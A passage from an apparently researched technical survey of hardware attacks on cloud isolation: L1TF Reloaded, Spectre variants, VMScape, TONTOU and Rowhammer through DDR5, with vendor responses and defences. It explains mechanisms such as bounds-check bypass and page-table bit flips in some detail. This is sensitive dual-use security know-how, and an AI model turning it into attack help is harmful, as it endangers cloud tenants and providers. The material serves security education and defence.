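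In a virtual machine, this bypassed the hypervisor's layer of translation, even when the hypervisor's tables were correct. Suppose a guest's page table refers to frame 7, which the hypervisor has mapped to frame 1,200 of the host's memory. A normal read goes to frame 1,200. If the guest marks the entry as absent, the processor skips the hypervisor's translation and looks in the cache for the host's own frame 7, which may belong to the hypervisor or another customer. Guests control their own page tables, so an attacker could put any host address in the entry.

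L1TF therefore crossed the boundary that had protected hardware-virtualised guests from Meltdown. It can only read data already in the L1 cache of the attacker's core, and that cache is small and its contents change constantly.

### The L1TF defences and the gap they left

Intel fixed L1TF in the hardware of later processors but couldn't fully repair the older ones with an update. Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues explain in *Rain* that the only complete software fix is to turn off the hardware support for the second layer of translation. The hypervisor would then have to do that work itself, which is so slow that cloud providers chose other measures. Those measures leave the flaw in place and are meant to keep other people's data out of the cache while an attacker can read the cache.

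One defense is to empty the L1 cache before a guest starts running. Linux can do this every time, or skip the flush if the hypervisor has run only code that developers have reviewed and consider safe. Skipping it saves time because the guest doesn't have to fetch its data again from slower memory.

Flushing isn't enough on its own because of hyperthreading, which lets one core run two streams of instructions at once. The two hyperthreads share the L1 cache, so an attacker on one can read data the other has just loaded. A provider can turn hyperthreading off, but if it rents out each hyperthread as a virtual processor, it has half as many to rent. The cheaper alternative is core scheduling, which allows two guests to share a core only if they trust each other. In a public cloud, this generally means both hyperthreads run the same customer's virtual machine.

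Hertogh and colleagues worked out what an attacker could still read under each combination, apart from the attacker's own data:

| Use of hyperthreads | No flushing | Flushing with exceptions | Flushing every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any guests share a core | Hypervisor and other guests | Hypervisor and other guests | Hypervisor and other guests |
| Core scheduling | Hypervisor and other guests | Hypervisor | Hypervisor |
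| Core scheduling, with one hyperthread paused while the other runs the hypervisor | Hypervisor and other guests | Some hypervisor data | Nothing |
| Hyperthreading off | Hypervisor and other guests | Some hypervisor data | Nothing |

Their measurements indicated that Amazon and Google both used core scheduling and flushing, with exceptions. This prevented one guest from reading another's data directly. But when a guest calls the hypervisor, the hypervisor runs on one hyperthread while the guest's other hyperthread keeps running. For that short time, the guest can read whatever the hypervisor loads into the cache. Pausing the second hyperthread would close the gap but make the system much slower.

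Linux's developers knew about the gap but doubted that anyone could exploit it in practice. The window was short, and the hypervisor normally loaded little of interest, mainly records about the attacker's own virtual machine. In August 2018, AWS announced in *L1 Terminal Fault Speculative Execution Issue* (2018) that it had updated all of its hosts with new protections and that customers didn't need to do anything about the infrastructure.

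### L1TF Reloaded

Hertogh and colleagues, most of them at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, found a way to make the hypervisor load data they chose. They called the attack L1TF Reloaded and disclosed it in August 2025.

The attack used a very common piece of code, in which a program checks that a number is within the bounds of an array and then reads that entry. An attacker can sometimes make the processor predict that the check will succeed and read far beyond the end of the array, before it detects the error and discards the result. A full Spectre attack needs a second read that reveals the value through the cache. Code with only the first read, known as a half-Spectre gadget, still brings the secret into the L1 cache, where L1TF can read it. Such code had seemed harmless. The hypervisor mapped all of the host's physical memory, so the attacker could target any of it, including other guests'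 memory.

In 2020, Google tried to remove all the half-Spectre gadgets it could find from KVM. The researchers later found another after a few hours of reading the code. They needed one hyperthread to make requests to the hypervisor and another on the same core to read the cache. Core scheduling helped them by placing their virtual machine's two virtual processors on the same core.

The attack read about one byte per second. At that speed, copying all of the Google host's memory, which the attackers assumed to be 825 gigabytes, would take around 26,000 years, so they had to find the key without searching the whole memory. Starting from the hypervisor's record of their own virtual machine, they followed pointers to the list of programs on the host, then to the victim's page tables, and finally to the memory of its web server.

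One misread pointer would have led the researchers to the wrong place. At the speed they used, they misread about 5% of bytes on Amazon's host and about half on Google's, where an undisclosed defence interfered with the readings. They therefore kept checking whether they had arrived somewhere plausible, and went back if they hadn't. For example, in a list whose entries point both forwards and backwards, the next entry should point back to the one they came from. They also checked that the two large numbers that make up the key were prime, because a misread number almost certainly would not be.

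On Google Cloud, 25 of 28 attempts recovered the whole private key of a victim's web server. Successful runs took 14.2 hours on average, including 10.9 hours to locate the array in the hypervisor's memory. That search took between half an hour and three days, while reading the key took less than half an hour. The researchers then added virtual machines that put heavy loads on the cache, disk and network, and sent the victim 100 web requests per second. All ten attempts under this load succeeded, in 15.2 hours on average.

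On Amazon's cloud, the attack read the hypervisor's memory and revealed that two victim machines were on the host, but it couldn't read either machine's memory. Amazon had removed guests' memory from the hypervisor's address space, so the hypervisor had no address translation for reaching that memory, even by mistake.

The researchers rented the machines as ordinary customers and had no inside information about the hypervisors. For safety, and with permission from Amazon and Google, they used whole hosts that no other customer shared. Both companies confirmed that their shared hosts run the same hardware and software, so the experiment is good evidence about isolation on a shared host. It doesn't measure how hard it is for an attacker to get onto a particular victim's host.

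### How Google and Amazon replied

Google accepted that the attack was a direct threat to its customers and paid the researchers more than $150,000, the largest reward its cloud programme had given. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* list the flaw as high severity in an entry of 11 August 2025. According to the entry, Google had been studying the remaining risk since 2018 and had applied fixes across its servers, so customers didn't need to act.

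In *Amazon EC2 defenses against L1TF Reloaded*, a post on Amazon's security blog, Saidi wrote that the guest data of customers on Amazon's Nitro system was "not at risk". Security Boulevard's *A New Security Threat to Public Clouds From Old Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that Amazon credited the system's design as well as its patches. CyberScoop's *Researchers determine old vulnerabilities pose real-world threat to sensitive data* reports that Amazon also called the research "impressive" and said it had sponsored part of it.

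The experiments support Amazon's statement about the memory the researchers tried to read, but they didn't cover every place where guest data might remain. Hertogh, Raymakers and colleagues (2025) told the companies in *Vulnerability Disclosure Report* that Amazon's hypervisor still mapped some of its records about a victim's virtual machine, which they eventually read. They urged Amazon to publish exactly what it removes, since its customers' security depends on those details. They also argued that reading the hypervisor's own memory could help an attacker exploit another bug and take control of the host.

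Neither company noticed the attacks, which ran on their production clouds over several months, although Google had been monitoring for some kinds of L1TF attack since 2018. A lack of detected attacks is therefore weak evidence that nobody has used the technique.

### Removing secrets from the hypervisor

Both companies installed a Linux patch that fixes the specific code the researchers exploited. But checking an array's bounds is so common that developers will probably introduce similar code again, and no tool can reliably find every case. Google also adopted a broader defence, called address space isolation, on its vulnerable processors. The hypervisor normally runs with a page table that leaves out sensitive data. It switches to a full table when it needs that data, and applies the slower protections only then.

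Amazon's and Google's approaches use the same principle as kernel page-table isolation, which is that transient execution can't fetch data through a translation that doesn't exist. This also protects against undiscovered flaws, as long as they depend on such a translation. Developers still have to decide which data is secret. Guests' main memory obviously is, but their data also passes through the hypervisor's working memory and its disk and network buffers, some of which are hard to remove. A cautious design treats everything as secret unless its developers have listed it as safe, and maps a guest's data only while the hypervisor is working for that guest. The hypervisor's own code and records have to stay mapped.

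Hertogh and colleagues rate the slowdown from removing memory in this way as low, and those from turning off or pausing hyperthreading as significant or major. They give no measurements for any of these defences. They also discuss a design that runs the hypervisor and its guests on different cores. This would protect the hypervisor's data too, but its designers had not reported its performance with more than one virtual machine.

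New processors, such as Intel's Cascade Lake server chips, fix L1TF in hardware. But cloud providers keep servers for many years. Hertogh and colleagues found that 4 of Amazon's 10 types of general-purpose machines with Intel processors, and 4 of Google's 20, might still run on vulnerable chips. They couldn't tell how many servers that represented.

A hardware fix for L1TF doesn't protect against later flaws of this kind. Researchers found further leaks within a core on Intel processors in 2019 and 2023. In July 2025, AMD disclosed two flaws in three generations of its server processors that could expose recently stored data or the contents of the L1 cache. Google Cloud had already blocked leaks between virtual machines when it announced the AMD flaws. Customers who wanted protection between programs inside one virtual machine had to use an operating system that supported the fix, and had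 to stop the virtual machine completely and start it again.

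## Spectre and shared branch predictors

Removing a secret from the attacker's page table stops Meltdown, but the program that owns the secret still has to read it, and Spectre attacks exploit that program. An attacker can manipulate the processor's predictions so that the victim's own code briefly takes a path it should not take. On that path, the victim reads the secret, which it has permission to do, and leaves a trace of it in the cache. *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated this on Intel and AMD processors and on Arm-based phone chips from Samsung and Qualcomm.

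Meltdown depended on processors that passed on forbidden data before raising a fault. Spectre causes no fault, because the victim is allowed to read the data, so separating the kernel's page tables doesn't prevent it. Constant-time code is only a partial defence. It keeps secrets from affecting which addresses a program reads when it runs correctly, but a misprediction can send a secret to code that wasn't written to handle secrets.

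### Skipping a bounds check

The simplest form of the attack, variant 1, gets past a bounds check in the same way as L1TF Reloaded, but it uses a second read to carry the secret out through the cache. Kocher and colleagues give an example of vulnerable code, which looks like this with simpler names:

```
if (x < size)
    y = table[data[x] * 256];
```

Suppose `data` holds 16 bytes, starting at address 1,000, and a secret byte with the value 75 is stored at address 1,500. The attacker can choose x, perhaps because the code is part of a service that handles requests. If x is 500, `data[x]` refers to the secret, and the check exists to prevent this access.

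The attacker first sends several valid values of x, so that the branch predictor comes to expect the check to succeed. The attack also needs `size` to be out of the cache and the secret to be in it. When the attacker then sends 500, the following happens:

1. The processor needs `size` to carry out the check and has to wait for it to arrive from main memory.
2. In the meantime, it predicts that the check will succeed and reads address 1,000 + 500. The secret, 75, arrives quickly from the cache.
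3. It uses the secret to choose an entry of the table, number 75 × 256 = 19,200, and fetches the line that contains it.
4. `size` arrives, and 500 is not less than 16. The processor discards the secret and everything calculated from it, but the line from the table stays in the cache.

An attacker who can read the table then times one read for each of the 256 possible bytes, and only the read for 75 is fast. Multiplying by 256 gives each possible byte its own cache line. An attacker who can't read the table can use Prime+Probe, or call the function again with a valid `x` and time it. The call tends to be faster if `data[x]` is also 75, because the line it needs is already in the cache.

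Kocher and colleagues read about 10 kilobytes per second this way on an Intel tablet. The processor ran so far ahead that the attack still worked with 188 simple instructions between the check and the read. Their JavaScript version read private memory from the Chrome process it ran in. Any service that runs several customers' scripts in one process faces the same danger.

Developers can stop variant 1 by placing an instruction after the check to make the processor wait for the check's result. They can also mask the index, which makes an out-of-range value harmless even on a mispredicted path. But they have to apply one of these fixes wherever an attacker might control an index, and L1TF Reloaded showed how easily they can miss one. Compilers can add masks automatically, but *dfence* (Davoli, Bognar and colleagues, 2026) describes this method as limited in scope and potentially inefficient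 and error-prone. In August 2026, the paper still described variant 1 as a critical concern.

### Redirecting a branch

A bounds check chooses between two paths, so a misprediction can only send the program down the wrong one. An indirect branch can lead almost anywhere in the program because it takes its destination from a register or from memory. A server might use one to call a different routine for each type of request. To avoid waiting for the destination, the processor predicts it from a record of where recent branches went.

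In variant 2, known as branch target injection, the attacker puts a misleading entry in that record. The processors that Kocher and colleagues tested used only the low bits of addresses to find an entry, and seemed to ignore which process had created it. The attacker's program could therefore imitate the jumps that led up to a branch in the victim's program, then jump to an address the attacker chose, even if the attacker's program had no code there. When the victim reached its own branch, the processor predicted the same address and started running the victim's code there.

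The attacker chooses an address where the victim already has a useful fragment of code, called a gadget. One kind of gadget reads memory at the address in register R1, adds the result to register R2, and then reads memory at the address now in R2. Programs often leave data from a request in their registers, so an attacker may control both registers.

Suppose the secret 75 is again at address 1,500, and the attacker sets R1 to 1,500 and R2 to 8,000. The gadget then reads address 8,075. With 64-byte lines, this brings addresses 8,064 to 8,127 into the cache, so the attacker learns that the secret is between 64 and 127. If the attacker repeats this with R2 at 8,032, the gadget reads address 8,107, which is in the same line. This means the secret is between 32 and 95, so the two results together narrow it to between 64 and 95. A few more rounds with other values of R2 give the exact number.

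Kocher and colleagues tried the method on a small Windows program with no bug for an attacker to exploit. They found a suitable two-instruction gadget in a system library and used it to read the program's memory. Even a very simple Windows program shares several megabytes of library code with other programs, so they had plenty of code to search for gadgets.

Their tests also indicated that a program could mislead the branch predictor for another program on the same core, whether the two ran at once on separate hyperthreads or took turns. They saw no effect between cores. A provider that never let two tenants use the same core would therefore have blocked the attack between them, but each tenant would still share cores with the kernel and the hypervisor.

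### Why each fix left a gap

Defences against variant 2 either avoid the predictions that an attacker can influence, or clear or isolate the predictor's records before more privileged code uses them. Trujillo and Yan, in *TONTOU*, a 2026 paper from MIT, trace how researchers got past one defence after another:

| Defence | What it does | How researchers got past it |
|---|---|---|
| Retpoline | Replaces indirect branches with return instructions, which use a separate record, and puts a safe entry in that record first | Retbleed made returns use misleading branch predictions |
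| jmp2ret (AMD) | Sends all kernel returns through one return instruction, which the kernel protects on entry | Inception corrupted the return record after the kernel had started running |
| Enhanced IBRS (Intel) | Keeps programs' branch predictions apart from the kernel's in hardware | Branch History Injection manipulated the history of recent branches, which helps select a prediction |
| Clearing or isolating that history on kernel entry (Intel) | Removes the influence of a program's earlier branches | Training Solo used branches inside the kernel to mislead other kernel branches |

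Retpoline failed on Intel processors because the record of returns could run out of entries. On AMD processors, a colliding entry in the branch record could make the processor mispredict the return itself. Intel's hardware isolation had a second flaw, Branch Privilege Injection. The processor updated its predictor after a delay, so a program could create entries that the processor then used for the kernel. A SciTechDaily article on the flaw quotes the remark that such gaps "have to be found one by one and then closed".

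These defences left the shared predictor in place and blocked the attack routes researchers knew about. Wiping the whole predictor whenever the kernel starts running would be more thorough, but Trujillo and Yan describe the resulting slowdown as hefty.

### VMScape: from a guest to its hypervisor

In September 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich published VMScape, an attack in which a program inside a guest influences branch predictions in the host. The earlier defences protected KVM, the part of the hypervisor inside the Linux kernel. But KVM usually works with a second program, such as QEMU, which emulates the guest's disks, network cards and other devices. QEMU runs in user space, as an ordinary process without the kernel's privileges.

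When a guest uses an emulated disk, the processor switches from the guest to KVM, which may pass the request to QEMU. The Linux kernel documentation's *VMSCAPE* explains why the existing defences did not cover this step. Linux protected user-space programs from each other when it switched between processes, but the guest runs as part of QEMU's process. QEMU could therefore run after the guest without a process switch and use branch predictions that the guest had left behind.

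According to SecurityWeek's *VMScape*, the processors' isolation didn't account for the different privilege levels within both the hypervisor and the guest. On AMD's Zen processors and older Intel ones, the record of branch destinations didn't adequately separate host from guest.

According to SC Media, the researchers used branch target injection to make QEMU speculatively execute a gadget, and evicted data from the cache so that the processor would take longer to detect the misprediction. They had to find branches in the guest that collided with the target branch in QEMU, and to work out by trial and error the addresses of QEMU's code and data, which the operating system randomizes.

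On an AMD Zen 4 processor, VMScape read QEMU's memory at 32 bytes per second with 98.7% accuracy. The researchers used it to find and extract a disk encryption key. SC Media reports that leaking the key took 128 seconds, enough to read 4,096 bytes. SecurityWeek quotes the researchers as saying that the whole attack, including the search, took 1,092 seconds, or about 18 minutes. The attack succeeded 43% of the time. If failed attempts take as long as successful ones and every attempt has the same chance of success, an attacker would need about 1 / 0.43 ≈ 2.3 attempts on average, or around 42 minutes.

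The attack affected AMD processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5 and Intel's Coffee Lake from 2017. The Linux kernel documentation lists more Intel processors that need protection, including Skylake, Cascade Lake, and Alder Lake and newer designs. On the newest of these, the weakness is in the branch history, and the researchers didn't demonstrate a complete attack.

It is less certain how far the result applies to large clouds. The researchers attacked an unmodified copy of QEMU in its default configuration. Wilhelm (2021), who was then looking for flaws in KVM at Google's Project Zero, thought it safe to assume that the big providers don't rely on unmodified QEMU for their customers' machines. A different program would have different gadgets, although it might still use predictions left behind by a guest. The researchers also didn't test other hypervisors such as VMware and Hyper-V, and trusted AMD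 and Intel to have warned the makers of those hypervisors.

Linux hosts normally run a separate QEMU process for each guest, so the experiment exposed data the host held about the attacker's own virtual machine, not another guest's memory. A stolen key could expose another customer's data if the provider used it for more than one customer. According to the kernel documentation, even when QEMU holds no keys, a program in a guest could use it to attack the guest's own kernel, because QEMU can reach memory that the program can't.

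### What the VMScape fix costs

Linux now clears the branch predictor after a guest has run and before QEMU runs again. It skips this step when KVM handles a request without QEMU, because the step protects QEMU. Programs that often make the guest switch to QEMU therefore slow down the most.

In *VMSCAPE optimization for BHI variant*, Intel engineer Pawan Gupta (2025) reports how much the VMScape defense slowed 21 tests of network transfers between a guest and its host on a recent Intel server. The worst slowdown was 12.5%, and the median was 2.2%. Gupta proposed clearing only the branch history on newer Intel processors, since that is the only part of the predictor that VMScape could exploit there. This reduced the worst slowdown to 3.8%. Network traffic makes a guest call on the host especially often, so a program that mostly calculates should slow down less.

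### Interrupts between cleaning and use

The VMScape fix cleans the predictor, and it works only if nothing corrupts the predictor again before privileged code uses it. Other defences make the same assumption, and Trujillo and Yan showed that it can fail. They call the problem TONTOU, for "time of neutralization to time of use".

Their attack used interrupts, which make a processor stop what it is doing and run kernel code, for example when a timer expires. Ordinary Linux programs can set timers. If a timer expires just after the kernel has cleaned the predictor, the interrupt code can leave new entries in it. Developers had generally regarded interrupts as noise that an attacker couldn't use.

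On AMD's Zen 2 processors, the gap is only two instructions long. Linux protects every kernel return on these processors with saferet, AMD's replacement for jmp2ret. Saferet adds a safe entry to the record of returns immediately before the return instruction uses it. To hit the gap more often, the researchers removed the two instructions from the cache, so that the processor had to wait for them. They then used Inception to corrupt the record while the interrupt code was running. In the kernel call they chose, about 2% of attempts hit the gap with registers they controlled.

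This was enough for a complete attack on Linux 6.14 with all default protections on. The attack read kernel memory at 5.47 bytes per second with 91.97% accuracy. In all ten attempts, the researchers worked out where the kernel had placed its code and data, usually in about nine minutes. They then searched the machine's 16 gigabytes of memory for the file where Linux stores passwords in scrambled form, as hashes. They found it in five of ten attempts, and an attempt took 18 minutes on average.

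Reading all of that memory at 5.47 bytes per second would have taken about a century. To read less, they filled over 10 gigabytes with their own marked data, which they could skip, and tested whether a page began with the right characters without reading it in full.

Trujillo and Yan had less success on other processors. On two Intel machines, interrupts caused mispredictions in 0.037% and 0.22% of attempts, but only in a test module that the researchers had added to the kernel. On Zen 4, interrupts caused none. The experiments tested attacks from an ordinary program on the kernel, not from a guest on its host, so the results matter most to tenants who share a kernel, such as customers in containers. The researchers warn that hypervisors may have similar gaps.

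AMD told the researchers that it planned to change the kernel. Intel's *TONTOU* (2026) states that existing guidance covers the behaviour and that the company plans no further guidance. Arm, whose processors use similar defences, classed the attack as "passive leakage", which it does not actively protect against.

Repairing the record of returns before the kernel resumes would probably stop the AMD attack. On older Intel processors, clearing the branch history again could make the Intel attack easier, because the attack requires the history to be the same on two occasions and clearing it in software would make it the same every time.

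### Evidence of real attacks

Root (2025), in *Virtual-machine escape*, an article for the security company Kaspersky, argues that researchers had not demonstrated a realistic Spectre attack before VMScape. In most experiments, the attacker's program was already on the victim's computer, and malware in that position has much simpler ways to steal data. Root considers Spectre unlikely ever to threaten home users, and a real VMScape attack on modern servers unlikely too.

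Root exempts clouds from the first argument, because cloud customers are supposed to be able to run any program on a machine they share with other customers. The claim about realistic attacks also leaves out the L1TF Reloaded attack on Google Cloud, which relied on a Spectre-style misprediction and became public a month before Root's article.

The attacks are slow. At VMScape's speed, reading a gigabyte would take about a year. But once the attacker has found a 128-bit key, reading it takes half a second, and the key may unlock a customer's whole database. The harm from a slow leak therefore depends on whether the memory within reach contains keys or passwords, and on how long they remain valid.

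There is little public evidence that criminals or spies have used these attacks. The public reports are mostly from companies saying they have found no such use. Intel says it has not observed a real-world end-to-end TONTOU attack on its processors. Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had exploited the Spectre flaw in Workers. Its search covered the last three years, according to The Hacker News.

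Such statements are only as reliable as the monitoring behind them. A Spectre attack makes no forbidden access that the hardware would report. The victim's program gives correct results, and the attacker appears to do little more than make ordinary requests and time its own reads. Some attacks create unusual activity, such as thousands of timers or constant cache misses, but a provider has to look for those patterns and distinguish them from customers' normal work. Google and Amazon both did not detect the L1TF Reloaded experiments on their clouds.

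The lack of reported cases could mean that attackers prefer easier methods, or that nobody has detected the attacks. The first explanation is probably true of most criminals. A Spectre attack has to suit a particular processor and software version, and many intruders can get what they want with a stolen password. That explanation is less reassuring when an attacker wants one valuable key and can spend months preparing. A provider that cites the absence of known attacks should therefore say what it monitors and whether it has tested that monitoring against a working attack.

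## Rowhammer in main memory

Rowhammer changes a victim's data, whereas the cache, Meltdown and Spectre attacks only expose it. A program that reads its own memory very quickly can flip bits in nearby memory that it has no permission to write. The processor's permission checks don't stop this, because the program accesses only its own addresses. The flaw comes from the way memory chips store bits.

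### Cells, rows and refresh

A computer's main memory is DRAM (dynamic random-access memory). It stores each bit in a cell made of a tiny capacitor that holds an electric charge and a transistor that acts as a switch. Whether the capacitor is charged determines the bit's value.

The cells form a grid, and all the cells in a row share a wire called the wordline. To read from a row, the memory controller raises the wordline's voltage, which turns on every switch in the row. The charge flows out to a set of amplifiers, the row buffer, which detect the bits and immediately write them back. This is called an activation. Later reads come from the row buffer until the controller closes the row by lowering the voltage. A typical row holds 8 kilobytes. Tens of thousands of rows form a bank, which has a single row buffer, so only one of its rows can be open at a time.

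Capacitors leak, so the controller has to refresh every row, usually every 64 milliseconds. Refreshing a row means activating it, which restores each cell to its full value.

Each activation switches the wordline on and off, which makes some cells in nearby rows leak faster. Kim, Daly and colleagues (2014), in *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them*, suggest that a voltage change on one wordline disturbs the next one and partly turns on its switches. They could not confirm this without examining the chips' internal circuits, and they list two other possible causes. A few activations do no harm, because the next refresh restores the lost charge. But with enough activations between two refreshes, a cell can lose so much charge that its bit flips, and the refresh then writes back the wrong value.

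Opening and closing a row takes about 50 nanoseconds, so a bank has time for at most 1.28 million activations between refreshes (64 ms / 50 ns). Kim and colleagues saw bit flips after as few as 139,000 activations, which would take about 7 milliseconds at full speed. Manufacturers have since made cells smaller and packed them closer together, so newer chips tend to need fewer activations to flip a bit.

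### The first survey

Kim and colleagues tested 129 modules of DDR3, the usual generation of memory at the time, from three major manufacturers. Bits flipped in 110 of them, including every module made in 2012 or 2013. The oldest vulnerable module dated from 2010, according to the later summary *RowHammer* (2016). In the worst case, one cell in 1,700 could flip.

The survey used special test hardware, but an ordinary program could also cause flips. It alternately read two addresses in different rows of one bank, flushing them from the cache each time so that the next read went to memory. On one 2-gigabyte module, this flipped about 22,900 bits with an Intel Haswell processor and 59 with an AMD processor that accessed memory half as fast. A control program that read only one address flipped none, because the row stayed open and the controller didn't need to activate it again.

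Reading memory should not change any data, and writing should change only the data at the address written. Rowhammer violates both rules. Kim and colleagues expected that an attacker could use it to take over a machine, but left developing such an attack to later research.

### Turning one flip into control of memory

Seaborn and Dullien (2015) used Rowhammer to gain access to all of physical memory on Linux by flipping a bit in a page table. Suppose an entry in a process's page table refers to frame 5, or 101 in binary, and the page table itself is in frame 4, or 100. If the last bit of the frame number flips, the entry refers to frame 4. The process still has permission to write to that page, so it can now rewrite its own page table. By entering other frame numbers, it can read and write any physical memory, including the kernel's. The processor allows these accesses because it checks them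 against the altered table.

A random flip would rarely be this useful, but weak cells tend to flip repeatedly, so the attacker can look for a suitable one in advance, such as one that changes a low digit of a frame number and still gives a real frame. A flip in the top digit would point beyond the end of memory. The attacking program also improved its odds by making the operating system create so many page tables that they filled most of memory. A corrupted entry would then probably refer to one of the program's own tables.

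Seaborn and Dullien saw bit flips on 15 of 29 laptops. They tested whatever laptops they had, so the proportion is weak evidence about laptops in general, and longer tests might have produced flips on some of the others. They saw none on desktop computers, possibly because those had ECC memory, which stores extra bits with the data to detect or repair errors. On one laptop, a firmware update raised the time to the first flip from under 5 minutes to almost 40. They suspected that the update made the memory refresh more often, which leaves less time to hammer a row between refreshes but may still leave enough to flip bits.

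### Flip Feng Shui and merged pages

An attacker who corrupts a page table inside their own virtual machine can reach only that machine's memory, because the hypervisor's second address translation still applies. To harm another customer, the attacker must flip a bit in the hypervisor's tables or in that customer's data, and normally can't choose where either is stored.

*Flip Feng Shui* (Razavi, Gras and colleagues, 2016) solved this problem with page merging, the memory-saving feature that Flush+Reload also used. A tenant that writes to a merged page normally gets a private copy. Rowhammer changes the page without writing to it, so the hypervisor never makes that copy.

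The attacker first looks for weak cells in its own memory. It then fills a page that has a suitable cell with an exact copy of one of the victim's pages. The hypervisor merges the two pages, and if it keeps the attacker's physical page, the victim's data is now in the weak memory. The attacker then hammers the neighbouring rows, which flips the bit for both virtual machines.

The attacker has to know the whole page in advance, so the target can't be secret data. But some public data is just as important to security. Servers that use the SSH remote-login system keep a list of public keys, and anyone with a matching private key can log in. An RSA public key contains a number n, the product of two large primes. Anyone who found those primes could calculate the private key, but finding them is infeasible for a real key.

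Flipping one bit of an RSA modulus usually gives a number with more factors, some of them small. For example, 3,233 is a miniature RSA modulus, equal to 53 × 61. Changing one of its binary digits gives 3,237, which is 3 × 13 × 83. For a real 2,048-bit key, about 11% of random flips produced a number that could be factored within an hour. An attacker can calculate the results of many flips in advance and choose one that works. If 48 flips are available and each independently has an 11% chance of working, the chance that none works is 0.89⁴⁸, or about 0.4%. The measured success rate with 48 flips was 99%.

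The researchers ran the complete SSH attack 300 times with new keys and virtual machines. It worked at the first attempt in 252 runs, with a median time of 5.3 minutes. In the other 48, the number didn't change or changed in a way they hadn't planned. They also attacked the software updates of a victim running Ubuntu Linux. One flip changed the address ubuntu.com to ubunvu.com, which the researchers owned, and another corrupted a key used to check updates. The victim then installed their altered software without a warning, and the whole attack took under ten minutes.

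These were laboratory tests on DDR3 memory with page merging turned on. Liu and colleagues had noted that vendors advised against merging and that infrastructure clouds seemed to follow that advice, although Razavi and colleagues describe merging as common practice in public clouds. The attack was therefore probably a smaller threat to infrastructure clouds than the success rate suggests. VUSec's *Flip Feng Shui*, a summary from the researchers' group at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, also advises cloud providers to turn merging off. Doing so uses more memory, since full merging would have saved 79% of memory across 1,011 virtual machine images.

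### Reading data through flips

Rowhammer can also leak data, because whether a weak cell flips depends partly on the bits in the rows above and below it. In *RAMBleed*, Kwong, Genkin and colleagues arranged for copies of a victim's secret to sit on both sides of an attacker's row. They then hammered the memory and worked out the secret from the flips in the attacker's row.

SecurityWeek reports that researchers used RAMBleed to recover a 2,048-bit RSA key from the widely used SSH program OpenSSH. Help Net Security's *Researchers devise RAMBleed attack to grab secret data from memory* gives a speed of 3 to 4 bits per second, so reading 2,048 bits takes about ten minutes. The attack works only if the victim program places its secret in memory predictably. ECC doesn't prevent the leak, because even a flip that the memory corrects can reveal the neighbouring bits.

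### Refreshing the rows at risk

Manufacturers responded by building target row refresh (TRR) into the next generation of memory, DDR4. TRR is designed to identify rows that a program is hammering and give their neighbours an extra refresh. Counting every row's activations would take a lot of circuitry, so the chips track a limited number of rows or sample activations. Manufacturers kept the details secret and advertised the modules as free of Rowhammer.

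Frigo, Vannacci and colleagues (2020), in *TRRespass*, tried the known attacks on 42 recent DDR4 modules and flipped no bits. They then studied how the modules' protection behaved and found that hammering many rows at once, in some cases 19, could overwhelm it. An automated search for such patterns flipped bits on 13 of the 42 modules, including some from each of the three major manufacturers. With the protection disabled, some chips needed only 45,000 activations to flip a bit, about a third of the lowest figure for DDR3, so the newer memory depended more on protection that outsiders couldn't inspect.

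TRR still worked on most modules because the attack hammered every row equally often, which made the rows easy to spot. *BLACKSMITH* (Jattke, van der Veen and colleagues, 2022) varied how often, when and how regularly it hammered each row. Its search flipped bits on all 40 DDR4 modules tested, and the paper concluded that memory was "perhaps in a worse situation" than when researchers first discovered Rowhammer. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026), which used similar patterns on GPU memory, put Blacksmith's highest rate at 550,000 flips per gigabyte.

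### Error correction on servers

Server memory usually has ECC that can repair one flipped bit in a 64-bit word and detect two. Two flips typically crash the machine, while three in the right places can go unnoticed. An attacker therefore has to flip three bits in a word at once, without first flipping only two.

VUSec's *ECCploit* (2018) used read times to find suitable bits on DDR3 servers. Reading a word takes measurably longer if the processor has to correct it, so an attacker can tell from the delay that a bit has flipped. The attacker finds weak bits one at a time this way, then flips three of them together. Finding suitable bits would take about 32 minutes if the attacker could observe flips directly, or up to a week with a noisy timing signal.

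DDR4 servers combine ECC with TRR, and researchers first demonstrated a complete attack on them in 2025. In *ECC.fail*, Kamadan, Wang and colleagues tested 30 server modules made by Hynix between 2017 and 2022. All 30 had bit flips on special test hardware, and 24 also had them in an Intel server with ECC turned off. With ECC on and the default settings, the researchers needed about two and a half hours to flip bits without crashing the server. They corrupted a public key in its memory, and the server then accepted signatures that the key's owner had not made. Intel considered the issue out of scope.

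### Phoenix and DDR5

DDR5, the successor to DDR4, has a stronger form of TRR and also corrects errors inside each memory chip. *Phoenix* (Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues, 2026) found that the new TRR had far fewer blind spots than DDR4's, and that they were spread over many refreshes. To exploit them, an attack had to stay precisely synchronized with thousands of refreshes, so *Phoenix* used a method that corrects itself when it loses synchronization.

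Researchers from ETH Zurich and Google disclosed the Phoenix attack in September 2025. It flipped bits on all 15 SK Hynix modules they tested, and a complete attack takes 109 seconds, according to The Hacker News' *Phoenix RowHammer Attack Bypasses Advanced DDR5 Memory Protections in 109 Seconds* (2025). The researchers also said that error correction inside the chip does not stop Rowhammer. Manufacturers use it mainly to get more working chips from each production run. Google calls Phoenix the first Rowhammer attack to gain higher privileges on a standard desktop computer with DDR5 in *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem*.

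Tom's Hardware's *Modern memory is still vulnerable to Rowhammer vulnerabilities* reports that the tests covered one manufacturer's modules on one AMD platform. Kamadan and colleagues mention earlier bit flips on some Samsung DDR5 modules, but nobody had studied those systematically. The results therefore show that DDR5 doesn't guarantee protection from Rowhammer, but they don't establish what share of DDR5 machines is vulnerable. According to Particle News' *Phoenix Rowhammer attack defeats DDR5 protections enabling rapid privilege escalation*, refreshing memory three times as often stopped Phoenix in tests but slowed the system by about 8.4%.

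### Counting every activation

JEDEC, the memory industry's standards body, added a more thorough defence to the DDR5 standard in April 2024 (*ARTA*, 2026). The defence, per-row activation counting (PRAC), gives every row its own counter, so the chip no longer has to estimate which rows a program is hammering. When a count reaches a set limit, the chip sends an alert to the memory controller. According to *Loaded Dice* (2026), the controller may continue normal work for up to 180 nanoseconds. It then pauses the memory channel one, two or four times, for 350 nanoseconds each time, while the chip refreshes the rows at risk.

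The protection depends on design choices that the standard leaves to manufacturers. *Loaded Dice* cites research on designs that would remain secure even if fewer than 100 activations could flip a bit.

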